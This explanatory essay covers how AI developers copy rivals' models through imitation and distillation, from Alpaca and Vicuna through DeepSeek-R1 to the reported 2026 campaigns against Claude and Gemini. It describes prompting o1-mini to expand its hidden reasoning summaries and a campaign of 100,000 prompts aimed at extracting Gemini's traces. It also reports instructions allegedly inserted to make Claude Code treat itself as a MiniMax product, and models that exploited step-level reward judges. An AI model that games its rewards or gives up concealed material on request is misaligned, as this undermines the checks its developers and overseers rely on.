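On standard tests the copies did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. The tests covered exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and factual questions of the kind that Wikipedia answers (Natural Questions). More imitation data did not help. Narrow imitation worked much better. For this, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the manner of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA on those alone. The scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31, were:

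| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After training on varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After training on 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

Some of these differences probably come from the format of the answers, so the table isn't a clean measure of knowledge lost or gained. The test gives credit only for an exact match with an accepted answer. Training a model to chat can therefore lower its score by making its answers wordier, while training it on thousands of two-word answers can raise it. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests.

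The copies learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training 81%. ChatGPT, asked a second time, used one 83% of the time. The base LLaMA answered in an authoritative tone 57% of the time and the copy 98%, the same as ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT and a copy explained how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both gave an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the copy's was entirely wrong.

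Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from its original training, and that a modest amount of further training mainly teaches it how to present what it already has. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the text a base model learns from. Training on such data may even do harm, by teaching a model to guess when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Larger base models, by contrast, scored steadily higher. They therefore advised open developers to build better base models rather than collect more of ChatGPT's answers.

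That only partly contradicts Sernau. A company with a much stronger base model would keep its lead, but a company whose only advantage was its assistant training could lose that advantage to anyone with an equally good base model.

The paper acknowledges limits to its experiments. Some of the test questions might have been in ChatGPT's training data. The copies learned only by imitating answers, although a developer could also use the leader's model to score a copy's attempts during reinforcement learning. The experiments on base models used size as a proxy for quality.

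Vicuna's makers soon published figures that fit the conclusion about style better than the one about ability. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score conversations out of ten. Vicuna 13B scored 6.39, compared with 2.61 for the LLaMA model it was built on and 7.94 for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Vicuna had closed about 70% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5. On MMLU it closed 22% of the gap, scoring 52.1 to LLaMA's 47.0 and GPT-3.5's 70.0.

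Training the smaller Vicuna on 3,000 conversations raised its chat score from 2.74 to 5.95, and using all the data added only 0.05. But its MMLU score kept rising with more data, from 35.2 for the base model to 47.1. It had already reached 44.1 with 184 million tokens, not much more than the 150 million at which Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement. So the amount of data does not explain the disagreement, and imitating chat may teach a model somewhat more than they found.

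### Selection for appearance

In terms of the Price equation, the imitators copied ChatGPT's style with little transmission loss but lost much of its factual accuracy. Selection could offset this loss if people abandoned the inaccurate copies, but the crowd workers mostly missed the errors. Darwin remarked that a breeder can act only on visible traits, and the same is true of customers. When they judge this way, copying spreads what looks good, and a developer gains more from spending a few hundred dollars on imitation than from building an expensive base model.

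Using a model as the judge does not solve the problem. GPT-4's ratings of the copies were in line with the crowd workers', although they favoured ChatGPT slightly more. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating the lists in them in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, Anthropic's model, wrongly rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at judging mathematics, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, though in only 3 when it first worked out its own answer.

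Unlike buyers, however, the crowd workers judged single answers that they didn't have to rely on. The researchers had also removed programming prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably. Customers would probably discover a bad copy soonest when using it for programming, because the code would fail. The pressure towards surface quality should be strongest where errors are slow or difficult to find, as with medical or legal advice. The licences for Alpaca and Vicuna prevented their sale, so how paying customers would have treated them is unknown.

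### Reasoning traces carry more than chat answers

Later work overturned the idea that imitation does little for problem-solving, but supported the emphasis on base models. The results differed because the later imitators trained on reasoning traces, which show the attempts, checks and corrections that led to a conclusion, while chat answers show mainly the conclusion.

Two researchers who had worked on Vicuna helped write *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The team trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition, the trained model answered 17 correctly, up from 5 before training. Every answer is a whole number, so a confident writing style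 can't raise the score.

To see what the student was learning, they altered 4,618 traces from another model, trained a fresh student on each version and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen) | 56.7 |
| Full traces with correct answers | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Correct traces with half the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
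| Correct traces with all the steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| No trace, only the worked solution | 49.5 |

The worked solutions resemble what a chatbot shows its users, and training on them made the student worse, much as in 2023. Traces helped even when their content was wrong, provided the steps came in a sensible order, so the student seems to have learned a way of working. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), students of this kind often go back over earlier steps and write words such as "wait" and "maybe". The words themselves matter little. When Li and colleagues removed sentences containing them, the average fell only to 63.0. This way of working leads to more correct answers, unlike ChatGPT's lists, though one could still call it a style.

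The student model also needs the right knowledge to reason with. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two generations of Qwen on the same 817 carefully chosen solutions, some from people and some from reasoning models. The models had the same size and architecture, but the newer one had learned from better mathematical text and code. The newer model scored 57.1% on the AIME and the older one scored 10.0%. This is better evidence for the importance of base models than the 2023 experiments, which varied only model size. Ye and colleagues think, as Gudibande and colleagues did, that such training draws out knowledge a model already has. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) warns that small training sets like theirs may not carry over to other subjects.

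Training on traces still works better than training on answers alone with newer models, though the size of the advantage varies. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter student on mathematics, science, medicine and common-sense questions. It answered 86% of test questions correctly after training on full traces and 78% after training on answers alone. When they adjusted all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, the score for answers alone fell to 55%, but this exaggerates the difference because that student had also lost the ability to stop writing. For models that operate websites, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.5% after training on the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% after training on its actions alone. The match between teacher and student also matters. *Where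 Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews research showing that small students often learn better from short solutions and that the strongest teacher is not always the best one.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Quartz wrote that the company had proved the "no moat" memo prophetic. In the memo, Sernau did predict that open models would catch up, but he expected small models to do it through cheap, cumulative improvements, and he advised against training giant models from scratch. DeepSeek trained its own large base model, which is closer to what Gudibande and colleagues had recommended.

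## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: reasoning models matched within months

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known model to write long reasoning traces. Before each answer, o1 tried approaches, checked them and corrected its mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, while the company's existing model, GPT-4o, solved about a tenth.

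OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose steadily with both more training and more time spent on each answer. It showed o1's reasoning traces for several problems. It did not say what problems it had trained the model on, how it had scored the model's attempts or whether o1 searched through several lines of reasoning at once.

Users saw only a model-written summary of each reasoning trace. OpenAI said it had to leave the raw traces unpolished to monitor them for signs of manipulation, and it didn't want to show them to users in that state. It also cited "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison complained that customers were paying for reasoning they couldn't read. Hiding the traces also meant that rivals couldn't simply collect them from o1 and train on them.

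### Who caught up, and by what route

The table shows some of the models that followed. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected or measured most of the scores for comparison with their own model.

| Date | Model | Route | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview, an early version of o1 | Original | 45% |
| September 2024 | o1, announced but not yet on sale | Original | 74% |
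| November 2024 | O1 Replication Journey, Part 2 (Shanghai Jiao Tong University) | Distillation from o1-mini, a smaller o1 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Not disclosed | 50% |
| Late 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | Not disclosed | 60% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on its own base model | 80% |
| January 2025 | Sky-T1 | Distillation from QwQ | 43% |
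| January 2025 | Bespoke-32B | Distillation from R1 | 63% |
| January 2025 | s1-32B (Stanford and others) | Distillation from Gemini | 57% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points and small differences mean little.

R1 came out about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and only about six weeks after 5 December, when OpenAI (2024) published its safety report for the full o1. R1 matched o1 on some tests but trailed it on others. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the two were level on the 2024 AIME and close in competitive programming. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%. On a test of obscure facts, R1 scored 30% and o1 47%.

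### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its method along with the model. A revised version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature in September 2025. It describes two models, R1-Zero and R1, which both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek built R1-Zero first, to see how far reinforcement learning could go without any examples of good reasoning.

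In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program could check the answers, by comparing a number with the correct one or by running code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

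$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and we ignore the reward for layout, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

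If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* calls a "decent guesser". When DeepSeek tried the method on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not meaningfully improve, and answers grew longer but became repetitive.

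R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of such reasoning at this stage. Part of the improvement came suddenly, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained R1 in four stages. AlpacaEval, in the last column, is a test in which another AI model judges answers to open-ended requests.

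| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| 1 | A few thousand readable traces | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| 3 | About 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered for correct answers, and 200,000 on other tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 |
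| 4 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems and on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The small starting dataset in stage 1 came mostly from R1-Zero. The researchers kept attempts that were correct and readable, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational first-person style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style because users prefer reasoning traces that read like someone thinking aloud. Training on this dataset made the model worse at mathematics at first. The later stages brought its mathematics back to about R1-Zero's level and improved its answers to ordinary requests much more.

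DeepSeek estimated the cost of R1-Zero, R1 and the training examples at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Like the prices of the 2023 imitators, this figure excludes the cost of the base model.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from stage 3 to train six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 29% of the AIME problems, about three times as many as GPT-4o.

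To find out whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher, the researchers took a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters and gave it more than 10,000 steps of the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero. They compared it with the distilled model of the same size:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
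| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation produced better results than reinforcement learning on every test. Training the student this way also took much less computation than reinforcement learning, which involved more than five million attempts at problems. But the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, a model twenty times as large that had been through its own reinforcement learning. It also covers only one base model and one training recipe. Developers can use both methods together, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve the distilled models, but it left that work to others.

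*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer with a small model therefore has good reason to copy a stronger one, but somebody must train that stronger model first.

### The accusation against DeepSeek

In January 2025, reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek might have trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid (gmt8press, 2025). OpenAI had a commercial interest in the accusation, since R1, which anyone could download, had just matched its flagship product in mathematics.

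In the peer-review documents published with the Nature paper, DeepSeek replied that R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek said it had trained the base model only on web pages and e-books and had not deliberately used text from OpenAI's models. But it had noticed that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and it acknowledged that the base model may have learned from these indirectly.

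Several facts support DeepSeek on the main point. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces, so DeepSeek could not have collected them through the public interface. DeepSeek says its base model's training text goes up to July 2024, two months before o1 appeared. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, which could not have learned from o1 because Alibaba had released it in August 2024. After this training, the model scored 22% on the AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own assistant version. The experiment shows that long reasoning can develop without o1, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek's much larger model learned from earlier OpenAI models.

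Outsiders cannot check the rest, because DeepSeek has not published its full training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the Nature paper, calls the disclosure of training data opaque. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it also obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers, but does not make clear which models they were used for. The assurance about web pages and e-books covers only the base model. The 200,000 examples on other tasks include some data that DeepSeek had used to train an earlier assistant. If OpenAI's outputs were among those examples, they probably affected R1's style more than its mathematics, since R1-Zero could solve nearly as many problems without them.

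R1 therefore probably did not get its reasoning ability by distilling o1. However, it is quite possible that DeepSeek's models learned something from OpenAI's, and DeepSeek acknowledges that they may have.

### Two cheap copies

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly distilled o1. In October 2024, the group had tried to guess OpenAI's method. They used a search program to explore many solution paths, then combined these into traces that included wrong turns and corrections. A month later, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* that distillation was easier and worked well.

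*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, explains that o1-mini showed only a summary of its reasoning, so researchers prompted it to expand the summary into a full trace. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of these reconstructed traces. The model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

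The paper's subtitle begins "Surpassing O1-preview through Simple Distillation", but the copy beat o1-preview by only one problem. By OpenAI's own figures, o1-preview solved 13.4 problems on average, slightly more than the copy. The copy was also far behind o1-mini, the model it was trained to imitate. When the researchers trained a general-purpose Qwen model on similar examples, one side effect was that its answers sometimes included fake web searches with made-up results.

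Huang and colleagues published the result partly as a warning. They believed many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it, and scored seven o1 projects for openness on a scale of 100. Their own two projects got 76 and 79, and the others got between 0 and 33. A low score is evidence of secrecy but not of distillation. For example, an early version of R1 got 20, but two months later DeepSeek published a detailed recipe that did not involve o1. Huang and colleagues also withheld some of their own work, citing OpenAI's terms.

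Huang and colleagues feared that distillation would stifle original research. They argued that a student model cannot surpass its teacher, and that groups relying on distillation will not invest in the computing power and search methods needed for real advances. They also feared that young researchers would learn "what works" instead of "how it works", and that only a few rich organisations would make breakthroughs. They offered no data on how laboratories were spending their time. Their claim that a student cannot surpass its teacher is plausible for distillation alone, but it doesn't hold for a student that improves further through reinforcement learning.

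The other copy, s1, took much less compute to train. Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford or the University of Washington, collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They discarded questions that two Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%.

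The researchers then blocked the model whenever it was about to stop reasoning and added the word "Wait" to the trace, which often led it to recheck its work. This raised the score to 57%, but the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions. The finished model beat o1-preview in mathematics but scored 60% on graduate-level science questions, compared with o1-preview's 73%.

Choosing the right questions mattered more than having many. Training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 chosen at random did much worse. Only 54% of the chosen solutions were correct, which fits the later finding by Li and colleagues that student models can learn from traces with wrong answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result to mean that the base model already had a latent ability to reason, which would mean that the seven chip-hours of training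 brought out an ability Alibaba had paid to develop.

### Outputs, recipes and proof of possibility

Three things spread between developers in these months. Some followers copied outputs, as the Shanghai group did with o1-mini and Muennighoff and colleagues did with Gemini. Once DeepSeek published its training recipe, others could use it. And from 12 September, even developers without access to o1's outputs or a description of its training knew that a language model could be trained to reason this well.

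Leaders have the most control over their models' outputs, since they can hide traces, limit how many questions a customer asks and ban accounts. Hiding o1's traces seems to have made copies worse without preventing them. The Shanghai group got 13 problems right with tens of thousands of reconstructed traces, while s1 got 15 with 1,000 complete ones. s1 did this even without the "Wait" trick and with a model less than half the size. The comparison is loose because the base models and questions also differed.

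Hiding traces also protects a leader only while its rivals hide theirs. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on traces they got from Gemini through Google's interface. R1, unlike o1, showed its traces to everyone, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted at the time. The s1 team soon made a better version of their model by replacing Gemini's traces with R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also records. DeepSeek had been a follower in September, but by early 2025 others were training models on its traces.

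OpenAI kept o1's training method largely secret, but rivals can still develop their own methods, and once one of them publishes, the others no longer need the leader's. DeepSeek published its method for training R1 and also released the model's weights, although in its own tests R1 without added filters gave unsafe answers more often than o1.

A developer cannot keep a capability secret once customers are using it. Knowing that an approach works is valuable because training can fail. Training R1-Zero took 512 chips about 198 hours, and a company will more readily pay for such a run if it knows that a rival's succeeded. OpenAI's graphs also showed that more reinforcement learning kept improving o1, so rivals knew where to spend their money. OpenAI could have delayed them by saying nothing until the full o1 was ready, nearly three months later, or by using the model only internally, but it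 would have lost publicity or revenue.

It is uncertain how much DeepSeek needed this hint. Its researchers had introduced the algorithm behind R1 in an earlier paper on mathematics, and their description of the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model may mean that they ran it before o1 came out. If so, R1 resulted partly from convergence, and o1's success mainly confirmed that DeepSeek was on the right track.

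### Whether the copies narrowed the range of methods

While nobody outside OpenAI knew how o1 was trained, rivals tried many methods. Huang and colleagues listed four ways to obtain long reasoning traces: searching through a tree of possible steps, recording people as they solve problems, having several models debate, and distilling a stronger model. They suspected that search was o1's real breakthrough.

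DeepSeek tried search too, using a method based on the one behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. But text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the model meant to guide the search was hard to train. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. Steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and models learned to exploit the system judging them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports both failures but cautions that they do not prove the methods cannot work.

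Developers knew that o1 had succeeded but not how, which probably widened the range of methods they tried at first. R1 probably narrowed it again, because its method of rewarding correct final answers was simpler than most of the alternatives and had produced a model that matched o1. Fewer developers then had a reason to find out whether a discarded method would have worked better with more effort. Followers could still vary the details. The Korean company LG, for instance, trained its EXAONE 4.0 to switch between ordinary chat and explicit reasoning, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes. Nobody seems to have counted the methods in use before and after R1, so the narrowing is an inference from developers' incentives.

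Distillation reduces diversity most directly, because a student model learns its teacher's way of reasoning, whatever method produced that reasoning. Huang and colleagues feared that distillation would crowd out original work. That fear looked exaggerated two months later, when DeepSeek matched o1 with a method it had developed largely in-house. But in DeepSeek's own comparison, a distilled model scored 73% and one trained without a teacher scored 47%, which gave developers of small models a strong reason to use distillation.

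## The large distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In early 2025, the accusation that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models rested on press reports of what OpenAI researchers suspected. A year later, American developers began to give figures from their records of queries to their models. Outsiders cannot inspect those records, and the developers compete with the companies they accuse.

### Three statements in February

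On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee that deals with competition from China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. Wildeford and Bearman add in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI described attempts to recreate the whole process of training a model.

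Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own account the same day, in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning traces, which users normally see only in summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says it noticed the campaign in real time and protected the traces.

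Google's report blamed companies and researchers around the world for such attempts and named none of them, but Yusuf Mahmood later cited it in testimony to the House committee as an accusation against Chinese companies. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that Google was assessing threats to its own products, and that such reports tend to portray the companies behind them as both victim and hero.

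Anthropic published the most detailed statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Much of this traffic concerned agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a multi-step task.

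| Developer | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
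| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the three companies accessed Claude through resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts. In some cases, other AI companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The DeepSeek campaign was the smallest but used Claude in the most varied ways. Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had mentioned using a teacher model this way in 2023 but hadn't tested it. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, much as the Shanghai group had done with o1-mini.

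Data that leads to particular employees is fairly strong evidence of who sent the queries, if Anthropic read it correctly, but weaker evidence of what they did with the answers. AI companies also query rivals' models to compare them with their own, and their engineers use those models to write ordinary code. Anthropic says the prompts were too repetitive for either purpose, with variations of one request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, but it published no test connecting the finished model to Claude's answers.

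Anthropic went further and argued that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement to support this. The claim also supports the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic already favoured, because critics had cited Chinese progress as a sign that the restrictions were failing.

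### The June accusation against Alibaba

Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters on a letter Anthropic sent to two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest campaign it knew of against its models. The number of exchanges in those six weeks was well above the February total for all three companies.

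Those figures come to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a developer that looks at accounts one at a time would probably miss such a campaign.

Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models* that the targets again included software engineering and agentic reasoning. Anthropic said the campaign resembled the earlier ones. Neither Freifeld nor Eastland reports how Anthropic connected the accounts to Alibaba, so there is less public evidence against Alibaba than against the other three.

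Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and private investors valued it at $965 billion. The accusation supported its call for the government to penalise companies that distil American models without permission, but it could also put off investors. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, how investors would react. Ritter said they might see Anthropic as strategically important, or they might doubt that it could stay profitable if rivals can copy its models. He expected the doubts to matter more.

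### The joint advisory of 8 September

In September the US government made the accusation itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024 (quoted in Security Affairs, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*). The agencies concluded that distillation was the "critical core" of how these companies develop models (quoted in Lyngaas, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*).

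The details below come from two summaries of the advisory, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | Alleged teachers | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Legal work, reasoning traces, agentic functions |
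| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Software engineering, mathematics, material for reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service, agentic work |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning traces, material for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Reasoning, coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning traces |

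The agencies also accused MiniMax of inserting instructions meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product. These summaries give no purpose for the instructions. MiniMax may have wanted to stop its own model from learning to call itself Claude, since useless quirks shared by two models can reveal copying.

Part of the advisory repeats what the accusers had already published. SecureWorld notes that the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, and the agencies' description of how fast MiniMax reacted to a new Claude model matches Anthropic's. So the advisory gives the February report official backing but may not be independent evidence for it. The advisory doesn't clearly confirm the June accusation either, because the activity that the agencies attribute to Alibaba dates from late 2025, according to The Next Web,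 months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter.

The agencies connected DeepSeek's campaign with the training of R1 and V3, but most of the models they listed as teachers came out after DeepSeek had released both. R1 appeared in January 2025, for example, while Claude 3.7 appeared that February and GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 released later in 2025. Some GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have influenced the originals, but they did not write long reasoning traces as o1 did. The advisory therefore gives little reason to think that the original R1 learned its reasoning from an American model.

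The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

### Which skills the followers wanted

If these accounts are accurate, the followers copied selectively. Anthropic says all three campaigns in its February report concentrated on the skills that most distinguished Claude from other models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* quotes the agencies as saying that the companies tried to distil "the best capabilities and proprietary features" of each American model. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies counted 18 American models among those Moonshot distilled.

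Selection here acts on separate skills rather than whole models, as Boudry and Friederich's point about mixed lineages would suggest. So if the copying works, a skill that makes one model stand out this year is likely to appear in several models next year.

Followers also changed what they copied. Anthropic observed DeepSeek asking Claude for answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as dissidents and party leaders, that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects, a trait Claude did not have.

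None of the skills in these lists is a safeguard. This is some evidence that followers select for capability and ignore safety, although the accusers chose which targets to report.

Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax's campaign was running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. The agencies took this as a sign that MiniMax was watching for new models and had systems ready to use them. The redirection is also the clearest sign of selection pressure. Hammond and colleagues count how quickly agents adopt their peers' successes as part of the intensity of selection, and by that measure the pressure was strong.

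A quick switch can be innocent, since ordinary customers also move to a new model on the day it appears, and software set to use the latest version does so automatically. Coding is also a large part of Claude's ordinary use, so a concentration on coding would not be suspicious without the repetitive prompts. The 24 hours cover only the time MiniMax took to start collecting answers from the new model. MiniMax still had to train on them and test the result, so the lag between the two companies was much longer than a day.

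### How large the campaigns were

Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of text compared with a model's full training set. Anthropic did not give the length of an exchange, so the table has to assume one. The agencies referred to billions of tokens and millions of exchanges, which suggests an average of roughly 1,000 tokens. Long reasoning traces and programs could raise that to 10,000, so the table uses both figures. It counts only Claude's side of each exchange and assumes a training set of 15 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported for V3. The last column compares the number of exchanges with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used in the third stage of training R1.

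| Campaign | Estimated tokens | Share of a 15-trillion-token training set | Exchanges relative to R1's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15–1.5 billion | 0.001–0.01% | 0.2 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4–34 billion | 0.02–0.2% | 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13–130 billion | 0.09–0.9% | 16 times |
| Alibaba | 29–290 billion | 0.2–1.9% | 36 times |

Even the largest campaign would therefore have added little to a developer's general training text. But all the campaigns except DeepSeek's were very large compared with the sets of examples that developers use late in training, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were nearly nine times the 17,000 traces that Li and colleagues used.

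The last column probably exaggerates the size of the bigger campaigns. An agent working on a program sends a new request after nearly every step, so a single task can take dozens of exchanges. If the average were 30, MiniMax would have collected about 430,000 complete tasks and Alibaba 960,000, which is about the scale of R1's examples. Developers also discard many of the answers they collect. But the counts include only the traffic to Claude that Anthropic detected. They are also a poor measure of the value of Claude's grades, since a grade may be a single number and still determine what a model learns from a long attempt.

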